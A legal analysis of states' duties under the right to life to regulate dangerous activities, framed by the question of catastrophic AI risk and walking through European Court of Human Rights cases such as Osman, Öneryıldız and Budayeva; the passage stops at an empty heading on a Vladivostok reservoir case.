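# States' right-to-life duties to regulate dangerous industrial activities, and whether they cover catastrophic AI risk

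## The right to life as a duty to prevent deaths

The right to life in international human rights law forbids governments to kill people outside narrow exceptions. It also obliges them to protect people from violence by others and from hazards that the authorities could control. Lawyers call this duty to act a positive obligation. Courts have ruled against governments under such obligations over rubbish tips, reservoirs and the illegal dumping of toxic waste. These cases raise the question of whether a government violates the right to life if it fails to regulate a private or public activity that may kill many people. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the newest candidate for such an activity, because some researchers and developers fear that its misuse, or a loss of human control over it, could kill very large numbers of people. The relevant law developed from far smaller events,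 and the applicants lost on the duty to protect life in all three of the early cases that set its terms.

### Two treaties and what their bodies can decide

The European Convention on Human Rights (the Convention) binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, including the United Kingdom. The United States and China are not parties, and Russia ceased to be one in 2022. Article 2 of the Convention protects life, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg (the Court) hears complaints from individuals who have first tried the available domestic remedies. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (the Covenant) is a United Nations treaty with more than 170 parties. The United States has ratified it, while China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it. Article 6 of the Covenant protects life, and the UN Human Rights Committee (the Committee), a panel of eighteen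 independent experts, monitors the treaty. The Committee can consider an individual's complaint only against a state that has also joined the Covenant's first Optional Protocol, which neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has done.

Article 46 of the Convention requires a state to abide by the Court's final judgment in any case to which it was a party. The Committee of Ministers, in which the Council of Europe's governments sit, supervises compliance. A judgment binds only the losing state, but in practice other governments and national courts treat it as guidance on their own duties. The European Court of Human Rights (2025), in a guide to its environmental case-law, says its judgments serve to "elucidate, safeguard and develop" the Convention's rules. The Court's Registry wrote the guide, which does not bind the Court.

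The Committee's decisions have less force. In its "views" on an individual complaint, the Committee sets out whether the state violated the Covenant and how it should remedy any violation. Neither the Covenant nor the Protocol makes these views binding, although the Committee maintains that a state that accepted the complaints procedure must cooperate with the Committee in good faith. The Committee also publishes general comments, which interpret articles of the Covenant for all the parties and do not decide a particular dispute. General Comment 36, on the right to life, is the one relevant to dangerous industries. In a 2010 case between Guinea and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the International Court of Justice held that it should give the Committee's interpretations "great weight". A government that departs from them should therefore be able to justify doing so, even though they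 are not legally binding.

A complainant before either body must first establish victim status and jurisdiction. Victim status requires that the alleged violation affect the complainant personally, so nobody can bring a case merely as a concerned citizen. Jurisdiction is the link between a state and a person that must exist before the state owes that person human rights duties. Under the Convention, jurisdiction is primarily territorial, with a few exceptions such as a state's effective control of an area abroad.

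### From a ban on killing to a duty to protect

Article 2 of the Convention opens with the words "Everyone's right to life shall be protected by law" and goes on to forbid intentional killing. Under the prevailing reading, the opening words require more than a law against murder. That reading appears in the European Court of Human Rights' *L.C.B. v. the United Kingdom* (1998), a case about British nuclear weapons tests in the Pacific. The applicant's father, a catering assistant in the Royal Air Force, was present at four detonations at Christmas Island in 1957 and 1958 and took part in the clean-up. His daughter, born in 1966, fell ill with leukaemia in about 1970. She argued that the state should have warned her parents of the danger and monitored her health from infancy, since doctors might then have found and treated the disease earlier.

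The Court held in a single sentence that a state must refrain from intentional and unlawful killing and must also take "appropriate steps to safeguard the lives of those within its jurisdiction". It cited a 1978 decision of the European Commission of Human Rights, which at the time screened complaints, and its own reasoning a few months earlier in *Guerra v. Italy*, a case about toxic emissions from a fertiliser factory. Almost from the start, then, the Court based the duty to protect life partly on a case about industrial pollution, although the judges in *Guerra* had relied on Article 8, the right to respect for private and family life.

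The Court then considered whether the United Kingdom had let the applicant's life be "avoidably put at risk". It looked only at the years from 1966, when the United Kingdom first accepted individual complaints, to the applicant's diagnosis in 1970. Measurements from the time of the tests indicated no dangerous radiation where ordinary servicemen were stationed, and officials in the late 1960s could reasonably have relied on them. Even if officials had had reason to worry about the father, the Court reasoned, they would have had to act on their own initiative only if it had appeared likely at the time that his exposure might create a real risk to the child. A 1990 study had found a statistical association between fathers' radiation doses at the Sellafield nuclear plant and leukaemia in their children, but an English judge who heard more than thirty expert witnesses in 1992 and 1993 was not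 persuaded that the radiation had caused the leukaemia. Since the link was still unproven in 1993, the Court concluded that officials could not be faulted for failing to act on it in the late 1960s.

The Court's reasoning is somewhat inconsistent, because it began by asking whether a risk had appeared likely and finished by asking whether experts had established a causal link, which is harder to show. The case still set a lasting pattern. Judges assess a state's conduct against the information available when it had to act, and on this authority a hypothesis without solid support does not put the state under a duty.

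### The *Osman* test

In *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (October 1998), the European Court of Human Rights set out the test that lawyers still cite. Paul Paget-Lewis, a London schoolteacher, had become attached to a pupil, Ahmet Osman. During 1987 he photographed the boy, gave him money and presents, and changed his name by deed poll to Paul Ahmet Yildirim Osman. Someone threw a brick through the family's window, burst their car tyres and jammed their front door lock with glue. In December a car Paget-Lewis was driving hit a van carrying another pupil, whom he resented. On 7 March 1988 he shot Ahmet's father dead and wounded Ahmet.

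The widow and her son complained that the police had ignored several warnings. The government accepted that Article 2 could require the police to protect one person from another in exceptional circumstances, but argued that they breached this duty only if their failure amounted to gross dereliction or wilful disregard of duty. The Court thought this too rigid. It held that an applicant need only show that the authorities knew or should have known that someone's life was in real and immediate danger, and that they did less to avert the danger than one could reasonably expect.

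The first condition is that the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of the risk at the time. A government therefore cannot plead that it never looked for the risk, but its officials are not judged with hindsight. Stoyanova observes in *Fault, knowledge and risk within the framework of positive obligations* that the Court has consistently attached this condition to positive obligations under the Convention, not only in policing cases. The Osmans' case failed mostly on this condition. The judges accepted that the school had passed on its concerns to the police over five meetings, but they did not think those concerns pointed to a killing. A psychiatrist had interviewed Paget-Lewis three times and found no mental illness, the education authority had let him return to teaching at other schools, and no evidence tied him to the vandalism. He had allegedly threatened to "do a sort of Hungerford",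 a reference to the town where a gunman had killed sixteen people that August, but the Court thought the threat was more likely aimed at a deputy headmaster.

The risk must have been real and immediate. In *Osman* it also had to threaten "an identified individual or individuals" and to come from the criminal acts of a third party, requirements that fit a stalking case better than an industrial accident. Recent judgments tend to use the phrase "real and imminent". According to the Court's environmental guide, a real risk is serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable, and imminence refers to how close the threat is in space and time.

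The authorities must also have failed to take measures within their powers which, judged reasonably, "might have been expected to avoid that risk". On its face, this wording requires less than proof that the measures would have saved the victim, but the Court was stricter when it applied the test to the facts. The applicants said that the police could have searched Paget-Lewis's home or had him detained under mental health legislation. The judges answered that one could not say these steps would in fact have neutralised the threat. An applicant who relies on the wording alone may therefore underestimate how much proof of causation the judges will require.

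Judges may not interpret the duty in a way that imposes an "impossible or disproportionate burden" on the authorities, because policing is difficult, human conduct is unpredictable and officials have to choose where to spend their resources. The police must also respect suspects' rights, and the Court declined to criticise them for giving weight to the presumption of innocence. This limit is closely related to the margin of appreciation, which is the room the Court leaves a state to choose its means and priorities. The margin is wide in difficult social and technical fields.

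Applying this test, the Court found no violation of Article 2. The European Commission of Human Rights had earlier reached the same conclusion, but only by ten votes to seven. The test has lasted. The European Court of Human Rights' *Article 2*, a running list of notable cases, includes *Kurt v. Austria* (2021). In that case the Grand Chamber, the Court's largest formation, again considered the scope of the *Osman* duty after a father had murdered his child.

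### Three duties, and a chemical store beside a school

*Osman* was about what officials must do when a particular danger arises. That is only one of three duties that Article 2 places on a state. To distinguish them, suppose that a company stores ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can explode, in a warehouse next to a primary school.

The framework duty requires a state to have laws and administration that deter and control threats to life. In this example, it would require rules on who may store the chemical, in what quantity and how far from a school, enforced by inspectors and penalties. According to the Court's guide, rules for dangerous activities should govern licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision, and must guarantee the public's right to information. A state with no such rules can be in breach even if no official knew of this particular warehouse.

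The operational duty begins when an inspector reports that the sacks are piled against faulty wiring. The authorities must then take practical steps, such as having the sacks removed or closing the school until they are gone. Having excellent legislation does not excuse a failure to act on the report.

If the warehouse explodes, the procedural duty requires the state to find out why and hold those responsible to account. The investigators must act promptly and be independent of the people whose conduct they examine. A state can breach this duty even if nobody could have prevented the explosion, because the duty concerns how the state responds afterwards.

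Judgments often refer to the framework and operational duties together as the "substantive" side of Article 2. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) likewise separates a general obligation to protect life by law from an obligation to investigate. A government can breach both, as Turkey did in the Court's *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), a case about a fatal explosion at a rubbish tip.

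### Protecting the public at large

The wording of *Osman* is hard to apply to the warehouse, because an explosion kills whoever is nearby and no official could name the victims in advance. If Article 2 required practical protection only for identified people, it would offer little against most industrial hazards.

In *Mastromatteo v. Italy* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights removed that restriction, at least in part. On 8 November 1989, near Milan, three men fleeing a bank robbery tried to take over a passing car, and one of them shot and killed the driver, a young man named Mastromatteo. The gunman was serving more than fifteen years for attempted murder, armed robbery and other offences. At the start of the month, a judge had granted him his first leave from prison, for two days, and he had not gone back. One of his companions was also a serving prisoner, allowed out to work by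 day. The victim's father argued that the authorities had helped to create the conditions for the murder.

The Court accepted that nobody could have known that this driver was in danger, and treated the case as one about the "general protection" of society, in which the relevant risk was to members of the public at large. It first examined the Italian system of prison leave, which required a minimum period in custody, good behaviour and a judge's finding that the prisoner was not a danger to society, and held that these safeguards were sufficient. It then examined the two decisions to let the men out. In both, the judges had relied on favourable prison reports and had found nothing in the files to indicate a real and immediate threat to life. The gunman's former accomplice had absconded on leave a few weeks earlier, but the Court did not think that this alone called for special caution.

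The finding about the system is open to some doubt. The Court was reassured by statistics showing that no more than 1.12% of prisoners on leave had absconded, and by stricter rules for prisoners with links to organised crime. But the statistics covered 1991 to 2001 and the stricter rules dated from 1992, so neither is strong evidence of how safe the system was in 1989.

The Court was blunter about causation than in *Osman*. The victim would have lived if the two men had been in their cells that day, but this was not enough to make Italy responsible. His father had to show that the death resulted from the authorities' failure to do what could reasonably be expected of them. Fault also decided the complaint about compensation. Italy had investigated the murder, convicted the killers and ordered them to pay damages, and the father could have sued the state for negligence. The Court held by sixteen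 votes to one that Article 2 does not oblige a state to pay compensation where nobody was at fault.

Judge Giovanni Bonello, the one dissenter on that point, thought that it should. He argued that society gains from the rehabilitation of prisoners but a stranger bears all the harm when the policy goes wrong, so the state ought to insure the people it exposes to the risk. One could say the same of many dangerous industries. His view did not prevail, so a death that results from an activity the state permitted is not in itself a breach. The applicant must show a fault in the rules or in the way officials applied them. It also matters that the killers in *Mastromatteo* were prisoners whom the state itself had decided to let out. That gave the state a closer connection to the danger than a government normally has to a private company's warehouse.

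## The rubbish tip explosion in Istanbul: Öneryıldız v. Turkey

The applicant in *Öneryıldız* lost nine relatives when a municipal rubbish tip exploded in Istanbul, and he became the first to win a case under Article 2 over an industrial hazard. Xenos's *Asserting the Right to Life (Article 2, ECHR)*, a study of how the right applies to industry, calls the case a turning point because the European Court of Human Rights had often declared a duty to protect people from industrial dangers but had never found a state in breach of it under Article 2. A seven-judge Chamber ruled against Turkey in 2002. The government asked for a rehearing before the seventeen-judge Grand Chamber, which also ruled against it in *Case of Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004).

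### The tip and the warning

In the early 1970s, four districts of Istanbul began tipping household refuse on a slope above a valley in Ümraniye, on the Asian side of the city. The city council was responsible for the site, which covered about 35 hectares, and government ministries had ultimate authority over it. At first the closest built-up area was about 3.5 kilometres away. Over the years people built houses around the tip without permission, and by 1991 some lived fifty metres from the refuse. Maşallah Öneryıldız, a former village guard from south-eastern Turkey, built his house there in 1988 and shared it with twelve relatives.

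In April 1991 Ümraniye District Council asked a local court to appoint experts to inspect the tip, because it wanted evidence for a damages claim against the city council and the other three districts. The experts reported on 7 May that the tip breached the national Regulations on Solid-Waste Control, which the government had published less than eight weeks earlier. No wall or fence separated the refuse from the houses, and the site had no system for collecting and burning the gas that rotting waste produces. The experts warned that methane can explode when it mixes with air in certain proportions, and that nothing at the tip would prevent this. They wrote "May God preserve us", since the damage could be very substantial with homes so close.

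All four councils had the report by 27 May. Istanbul City Council and two of the districts asked the court to set it aside, saying they had not known about the inspection, but they never followed up their applications. The Prime Minister's Environment Office accepted the findings and urged the authorities to bring the tip into line with the regulations. In August 1992 the mayor of Ümraniye, Şinasi Öktem, went to court again, this time to stop the dumping and have the tip closed temporarily. The city council opposed him, saying it had already invited bids to redevelop the site. It accused Ümraniye of bad faith for doing nothing to decontaminate the tip since the district council was created in 1987.

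The city was planning replacement sites and expected to complete them during 1993. Ümraniye gave notice that it would allow no more dumping after 15 May of that year. The tip exploded at about eleven in the morning on 28 April 1993. The refuse slid down the slope and buried about ten houses. Thirty-nine people died, among them Öneryıldız's wife, a second partner and seven of his children.

The local council afterwards covered the tip with earth and installed air ducts, which is close to what the 1991 regulations had required. According to the 2002 Chamber judgment on BAILII, a free legal database, two monuments to the victims stand on the site.

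### Blame in eighths

The public prosecutor asked three professors of civil engineering to divide responsibility for the disaster between the authorities and the victims. They assigned two eighths to Istanbul City Council, which had neither dealt with technical problems dating from the tip's first years nor offered the districts another site. They assigned another two eighths to Ümraniye District Council, which had adopted a development plan without the 1,000-metre uninhabited buffer zone that the regulations required, and had done nothing to stop illegal building even after the 1991 report. The Ministry of the Environment received one eighth for failing to monitor the tip, and the government one eighth for repeated amnesties that encouraged illegal building.

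The professors assigned the remaining two eighths of the blame to the residents, for endangering their families by settling beside a mountain of waste. The council that ran the tip received the same share. The criminal court that later tried the two mayors judged the residents more harshly. It compared the mayors to someone who shoots into a crowd and then denies any intention to kill, but it also held that the "main error" was to build houses below a hillside tip, and that the residents were responsible for it. Öneryıldız and his neighbours were under criminal investigation until April 2003, when the time limit for charging them expired.

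### What the rules for a dangerous activity must cover

The Court held in paragraphs 71 to 73 that the duty to protect life under Article 2 applies to "any activity, whether public or not", that may put the right to life at stake, and all the more to industrial activities, which are dangerous by nature. Turkey had argued that Article 2 did not apply to accidents of this kind, since otherwise merely living near an airport, a nuclear power station or a munitions factory might amount to a violation. The judges consider how harmful the activity is, how remote the risk was and whether anyone acted deliberately only at the next stage, when they decide whether the state did enough. Article 2 therefore protects a person who lives beside a munitions factory, but that person has no valid complaint if the state has regulated the factory properly.

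In paragraphs 89 and 90 the Court explained what the framework duty requires for dangerous activities. The rules must suit the activity's special features, particularly the level of risk to human life. They must govern licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision, and must require everyone concerned to take practical measures to protect the people at risk. The Court placed particular emphasis on the public's right to information, which it had recognised under Article 8 in *Guerra*, the fertiliser factory case. The rules must also provide procedures, adapted to the technology, for identifying faults in the process and mistakes by those responsible at different levels.

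Paragraph 90 is general enough to fit almost any industry, and it contains no technical standards. Xenos tries to make it more definite by separating the measures that a state must always have in place, such as licensing, inspection and the studies on which safety standards rest, from the practical steps that a particular site calls for, such as repairing a defect or warning the neighbours. If the danger becomes immediate, he argues, the authorities should close the plant until they have dealt with it. He also shows how these measures depend on one another. Authorities can't warn people of a danger if nobody has collected the information, and they will rarely discover an immediate danger unless they have already been inspecting the site. On this view, industrial regulators have to look for hazards themselves, whereas police officers usually act on a report from somebody else.

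The Court mentioned three priorities that appear in the waste rules of many European states: keeping tips away from housing, preventing landslides, and eliminating the risk of fire or gas explosions. It described these only as common practice, and later used that practice as one reason for thinking that Turkey could have done more. Xenos goes too far in treating the three priorities as minimum standards that every party to the Convention must meet.

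Xenos's most important claim is that a state must start regulating an industry well before any immediate danger exists. He infers this from the Grand Chamber's general principles on regulation, which leave out the *Osman* test of whether a danger was real and immediate, even though the Turkish government had complained that the Chamber had not properly applied it. He is surely right, since licensing that began only once the danger was immediate would come too late to protect people. But the Court did rely on a real and immediate risk when it considered the practical steps that the authorities should have taken at Ümraniye. Because the risk there was immediate, the judges did not have to decide whether poor regulation is enough for a violation before any immediate danger has arisen.

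An early decision shows how a state can satisfy the test. In *Bone v. France* (2005), which Xenos discusses, parents complained that their son would not have died if the railway had fitted a system to lock its train doors. The Court asked whether safety rules existed and whether the company knew and applied them, and found that both conditions were met. The boy had opened the door away from the accessible part of the platform, despite a warning notice. The complaint failed even though a further precaution might have saved him.

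### Rules that Turkey had but did not apply

Turkey's 1991 regulations prohibited rubbish tips within 1,000 metres of housing and banned new housing around operating tips. They also required tips to have a fence and a system of vertical and horizontal drains, so that methane could be released safely or used for energy. Legislation from 1966 allowed the authorities to demolish illegal buildings immediately. The European Court of Human Rights acknowledged in paragraph 97 that safety regulations were in force for both tips and slum clearance. It therefore had to consider whether these rules were adequate and whether officials had followed them.

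The Court nonetheless concluded in paragraph 109 that the regulatory framework was "defective". The tip had opened and operated in breach of technical standards, and there was no coherent system of supervision to push the responsible officials to protect the public or make the various authorities work together. This is a demanding reading of the framework duty, because having laws does not satisfy it if one public body can ignore them for years while others write letters and go to court.

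In paragraphs 98 to 101, the Court considered what the authorities knew about the danger. It called the expert report a "decisive factor", and regarded the councils' attempts to have it set aside as a sign of a dispute over powers, or even as delaying tactics. It also reasoned that the departments supervising the tip could not have been unaware of the danger of methane, particularly as there were specific regulations on the subject. Various authorities had also been notified of the danger by 27 May 1991 at the latest. Turkey therefore knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to people living near the tip, and had to take whatever practical measures were necessary and sufficient to protect them.

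The government replied that the danger was not immediate, and that a state should deal with such problems through general policy. The Court answered that the risk of an explosion had existed long before the experts described it, and could only have grown while the site operated in the same conditions. Almost two years passed between the experts' report and the explosion. The Court evidently considered a danger immediate if the conditions for an explosion were already present and nobody was doing anything to change them, even if a disaster was not expected within days or weeks.

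The government also argued that Öneryıldız had broken the law by choosing to live beside a rubbish tip. It relied on *Chapman v. the United Kingdom* (2001), in which the Court had said that it would be slow to protect people who knowingly set up home unlawfully on an environmentally protected site. In paragraphs 104 to 106, the judges answered that the Turkish state had encouraged illegal settlement. Parliament had passed more than eighteen amnesty laws for such settlements. The authorities had left the family undisturbed for almost five years and charged residents council tax and fees for public services, and the government could not show that anyone had considered demolishing the house. In *Chapman*, by contrast, the British authorities had not remained passive.

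The residents also had no information from anyone that would have helped them judge the risk. The Court added in paragraph 108 that a warning alone would not have been enough, because the authorities also had to make the tip safer. This matters for any activity whose operators publish its dangers but carry on as before.

Turkey's best argument was that the Court was in effect asking it to evict thousands of people, rebuild a whole settlement and move a tip more than twenty years old, all overnight. Turkey said such projects needed planning and money, and that the residents were known to resist them. The Court accepted in paragraph 107 that it should not choose Istanbul's urban policy, and that Turkey could rely on a wide margin of appreciation and on the limit that *Osman* sets on states' burdens. (It later allowed states even more room over natural hazards.) But it found that the city could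 have taken the much smaller step of installing a gas-extraction system in time, without evicting anyone. Turkish regulations already required such a system, and the Court thought it would not have diverted too much public money.

The Court said only that the system "could have been an effective measure". It did not estimate the system's cost or require proof that it would have prevented the explosion. This test is easier for applicants to meet than the one the Court had applied to the facts of *Osman*, where the judges doubted that a search or detention would have stopped the killer. The difference is probably partly because the effect of draining methane is easier to predict than what an obsessed man will do after a police search.

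### When officials must face criminal charges

States do not have to prosecute anyone for most accidental deaths. The Court repeated in paragraph 92 that, when nobody caused the death intentionally, civil or administrative proceedings may be enough, and sometimes even disciplinary ones. It had taken that position in *Calvelli and Ciglio v. Italy* (2002), a case about a doctor's negligence at a birth.

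Paragraph 93 makes an exception for dangerous activities where people die in events for which public authorities are responsible, and the authorities' negligence goes beyond an error of judgment or carelessness. The authorities must have fully realised the likely consequences and still failed to use their powers to take necessary and sufficient measures. A failure to charge or prosecute those responsible may then violate Article 2, whatever other remedies the victims can pursue. The Court borrowed this approach from cases about killings by soldiers and police officers. It reasoned that in both settings the authorities are often the only ones with the knowledge to establish what happened, so a bereaved family cannot easily prove its case alone.

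Under the judgment, the procedural duty requires the state to open an investigation on its own initiative and pursue it with "exemplary diligence and promptness". Investigators must look for shortcomings in the regulatory system as well as the physical cause, and identify the officials involved. Any trial must also meet the requirements of Article 2. Victims have no right to a conviction or a particular sentence, but national courts should not be prepared to let offences that endanger life go unpunished.

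Xenos defends the different treatment of doctors and industrial regulators. He argues that medicine is somewhat unpredictable, and a death may result from one person's mistake. Industry operates in more predictable conditions, and its accidents often come from systematic failures by the people whose job is to prevent them. He also thinks that the whole system of preventive duties depends on the fear of punishment, though this may overstate the importance of criminal law.

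The Turkish investigators did well by this standard. Police interviewed the victims on the day of the explosion, the Ministry of the Interior opened an inquiry the next day, and the prosecutor began his own the day after. The prosecutor thought two offences were relevant. Negligence in public duties carried three months to a year in prison, and causing death by negligence carried four to ten years if more than one person died. But under a 1914 law, an administrative council had to decide whether to prosecute public officials. It dropped the case against the ministry and the government, and sent only the mayors of Istanbul and Ümraniye for trial, on the lesser charge.

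In April 1996 the criminal court convicted both men and gave them the minimum sentence of three months in prison. It converted the prison terms into fines of 610,000 lira, worth about €9.70 at the time, and then suspended them. The Court called the fines "derisory", but its main objection was to the charge of negligence in public duties, which had nothing to do with endangering life. The trial had therefore left open whether anyone was responsible for the deaths, so Turkey had breached the procedural duty as well.

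Judge Rıza Türmen, the only judge to dissent on this point, thought it contradictory to praise the investigation and then condemn the verdict based on it. He saw little difference between the mayors and the doctor in *Calvelli and Ciglio*, who knew that a birth was high-risk but was absent for it. His comparison is partly persuasive, because the Court never expressly stated that the mayors had "fully realised" what would happen. But it did find that various authorities had known of the risk for almost two years, and it referred elsewhere to the state's "gross negligence". The city council had also opposed attempts to make it act, which is worse than inattention. Still, the Court left the boundary between ordinary and criminal negligence somewhat unclear.

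### The votes and the awards

All seventeen judges agreed that Turkey had failed to take appropriate steps to prevent the deaths, and sixteen found that it had also breached its procedural duty. The Court held, by fifteen votes to two, that Turkey had failed to protect Öneryıldız's house and belongings and that it had not given him an effective remedy in Turkey. An Istanbul court had awarded him and his sons the equivalent of about €2,285 in 1995. It refused to count his electrical appliances, reasoning that houses in the slum had no electricity, and the authorities never paid him anything.

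The Grand Chamber awarded Öneryıldız and his three surviving sons €33,750 each for their suffering. He also received $2,000 for funerals, €10,000 for lost financial support, €1,500 for household goods, and legal costs. He received nothing for the house itself, because the city had sold him a subsidised flat and the Court calculated that he had made a profit on it.

The Chamber had been less united in 2002, when it found a violation of Article 2 by five votes to two. The *Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judges Türmen and Maruste* (2002) accepted that both mayors knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk and had negligently failed to act. The two judges would still have found no violation, because they thought that the applicant's illegal building could not be disregarded and that the Turkish courts had done enough by convicting the mayors and awarding compensation.

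This reasoning lets a remedy after the deaths make up for a failure to prevent them. Türmen partly abandoned it two years later, when he voted with the rest of the Grand Chamber on the duty to prevent the deaths. The Grand Chamber rejected the idea less firmly than one might expect. It held that the compensation made no difference because the award came late and Turkey had never paid it. A government that had paid promptly and in full would have had a better argument.

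The Committee of Ministers' resolution *Case of Öneryıldız against Turkey* (2022) ended supervision of Turkey's compliance with the judgment, eighteen years after the Court delivered it. The Committee said it was satisfied with Turkey's measures in this case, but it was still examining, in another group of cases, the failure to hold Turkish officials fully accountable for fatal accidents.

### A public site and a familiar danger

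Two features made the case easier to decide than many that might follow. The first is that public authorities ran the tip. The Court said in paragraph 101 that Turkey had to protect the residents "especially" because the authorities had themselves set up the site and authorised its operation. Xenos thinks ownership should make no difference, since the state can regulate private companies too. The words "whether public or not" in paragraph 71 support him, but his example of a private factory is *Guerra*, which the Court decided under Article 8. The rule on criminal charges is harder to apply to private sites, because the Court framed it around the negligence of state officials and bodies. *Öneryıldız* does not establish whether that rule would cover an official who only licensed a private plant or failed to inspect it.

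The danger was also well understood. Chemists could explain how waste produces methane and at what concentration it explodes, and the remedy was commonly used elsewhere in Europe. Once the councils dropped their challenge to the 1991 report, nobody seriously disputed the science. Xenos argues that a state may be on notice of a danger even without official European standards, for instance through independent research or earlier accidents. This reading is sensible, but the judges had national regulations and a report on the site itself. They did not have to decide what a state must do when experts disagree about whether a danger exists, or when nobody can yet reliably control it.

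## A mudslide and a flood: Budayeva v. Russia and Kolyadenko v. Russia

In *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008), residents of a town in the Caucasus complained to the European Court of Human Rights that officials had failed to protect them from a mudslide. Unlike the danger in *Öneryıldız*, which the authorities had created and knew how to remove, the mudslide was a natural hazard that no government could prevent. The Court held that the duty to protect life still applies to such hazards, but that states have more room to decide what to do than they have over dangerous activities run by people. *Kolyadenko and Others v. Russia* (2012) concerned a flood in a city on the Pacific coast. Russia again blamed the weather, but the floodwater had come from a reservoir.

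### The warnings at Tyrnauz

Tyrnauz is a town of about 25,000 people near Mount Elbrus, in the Russian republic of Kabardino-Balkariya. Soviet planners drew up its layout in the 1950s as part of a large industrial project, although two rivers prone to mudslides run through it. The first recorded mudslide there was in 1937, and others followed almost every year. In 1965 engineers finished a structure to collect the mud, which needed repairs after a severe mudslide in 1977 but apparently gave the town enough protection for 35 years. Early in 1999 the authorities added a dam upstream, 160 metres long and 38 metres high, but a mudslide wrecked it on 20 August that year.

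M. Zalikhanov directed the Mountain Institute, the state agency that monitored the slopes. He later told a newspaper that he had refused to sign the papers accepting the dam because he feared that even a fairly weak mudslide would break it. Ten days after the dam failed, he asked the republic's president for money to survey the damage and set up radio posts in the upper valley so that observers could warn the town. In January 2000 his institute told the republic's prime minister that rebuilding the dam did not seem feasible, and that observation posts were therefore necessary to avoid deaths. It offered to provide the staff and equipment, and asked for 100,000 roubles (about €4,000 at the exchange rate the Court used for another payment in the case) for supplies and transport.

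In March the head of the district administration wrote to the prime minister that another mudslide could cause record losses "and, probably, casualties". At a meeting in the republic's Ministry for Disaster Relief on 7 July, the institute repeated its request for observers. The authorities apparently carried out none of these proposals.

Mud reached the town at about eleven at night on 18 July 2000. Residents fled, some of them into the mountains. By morning the mud had gone down and the water, gas and electricity were working again, so people went home. The government later claimed that an evacuation order was still in force, but residents had seen no barriers or warnings, and a friend of one family said the police had told her that people could go back in. At one that afternoon a stronger mudslide destroyed what remained of the dam and carried the wreckage into the town, where part of a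 nine-storey block of flats collapsed. Vladimir Budayev, aged 47, died while helping his wife's parents escape. The official death toll was eight, though the applicants alleged that another nineteen were missing.

On 3 August prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation. In December the district administration stated in writing that it had received no warning of a mudslide in the previous two years, although its head had sent one nine months earlier. Budayev's widow and other residents sued the authorities and lost. The local court reasoned that nobody could have predicted or stopped the mudslide, because engineers had designed the dam for a flow of 500 cubic metres a second and the flow had reached 2,000.

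### How much room the state has

Paragraphs 128 to 137 of *Budayeva* give the Court's fullest early account of how much freedom a state has in meeting its duty to protect life. The Court began with the framework duty and repeated the *Öneryıldız* requirements for rules on dangerous activities. It then held that the state can in principle choose which practical measures to take, and that a state that fails to take a measure provided for in its own law may still meet its duty in another way.

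The Court also repeated the *Osman* limit on imposing impossible or disproportionate burdens on states, and derived it from their wide margin of appreciation. It added in paragraph 135 that this limit deserves even greater weight in emergency relief after a meteorological event, "which is as such beyond human control", than in dangerous activities run by people.

To decide whether a state has done enough, the Court considers whether officials obeyed domestic law, how they reached their decisions, what studies they commissioned and how complex the problem was. For natural hazards, the duty depends on whether the facts pointed to an imminent and clearly identifiable danger, especially one that keeps returning to a particular inhabited area. The extent of the duty varies with the origin of the threat and how far the authorities can mitigate it.

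Russia called the mudslide an act of God. The Court accepted that it was exceptionally strong but did not think this mattered much. Officials knew that a mudslide of any size could devastate the town while its defences were in disrepair. They also knew what work was necessary and when. The government gave no reason for leaving it undone, and it found money to rebuild the defences only after the disaster. Without observers in the mountains, officials could not estimate when the mud would arrive or how long it would last, so they sent out the loudspeaker vans only once mud was in the streets.

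Because a state may choose its own means, the Court looked beyond the measures the applicants had named and asked Russia what else it had done to keep residents safe, such as restricting building. Russia mentioned only the dam and the mud collector, neither of which it had maintained. The Court concluded that the authorities, in using their discretion, had taken "no measures at all", and it unanimously found a violation of Article 2. The margin of appreciation protects a government's choice between measures, so a government that relies on it has to show that it made such a choice. Russia would have had a much better defence if it had given up on the dam and moved families out of the mud's path, or paid for the observers.

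In paragraph 159 the Court described these failings as a failure to establish a legislative and administrative framework. That is an odd description, because in most cases the authorities had failed to act on specific warnings, and such failures normally come under the operational duty. An applicant with good evidence of ignored warnings would be wise to plead both duties.

Russia had also breached the procedural duty. The prosecutor established that a collapsing building had killed Budayev but did not ask why the town's defences had failed. The civil courts expected residents to prove how much of the damage came from negligence rather than from an unavoidable natural disaster. Only the authorities had the information needed to prove this, yet the courts refused to call witnesses or appoint an expert. The Court held that the rules on investigating industrial accidents can also apply to natural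 disasters if the state may have been responsible for preventing the deaths.

Only one of the five applications concerned a death in the applicant's immediate family, but the Court accepted all five under Article 2 because the mudslide had plainly threatened the survivors' lives. It awarded Budayev's widow €30,000, her sister €15,000 and each of the other four applicants €10,000.

### Why the flats were different

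The applicants had also lost their homes, and they relied on Article 1 of Protocol No. 1 to the Convention, which protects property. In *Öneryıldız* the Court had held that the authorities had to do as much to protect the residents' houses as to protect their lives. In *Budayeva* it held that the authorities had to do everything within their power in disaster relief to protect lives, but only what was reasonable to protect property. The Court said that natural disasters did not call for as much state involvement as dangerous activities.

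It was also hard to show that the state's failures had caused the damage. The mudslide was so strong that nobody could say how much damage well-maintained defences would have prevented, and an early warning would not have saved a block of flats. The state had given residents free replacement housing, or money towards it, and 13,200 roubles (about €530) for their belongings without requiring proof of loss. The Court considered this compensation sufficient and found no violation.

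These doubts about the defences also help to explain the ruling on Budayev's death. The Court found a causal link between the authorities' failings and his death. If repairing the dam and clearing the collector might not have held back the mud, that link must depend mainly on the missing warning and the ineffective evacuation order, since people who are warned in time can leave a building.

The Court said that states have especially wide discretion over natural hazards, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that they must do everything in their power to protect life from them. The most sensible reading is that states can choose which measures to take, but have less discretion when experts have identified one that is cheap and likely to save lives. Russia's officials had no alternative plan when the institute asked for €4,000.

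### The reservoir at Vladivostok

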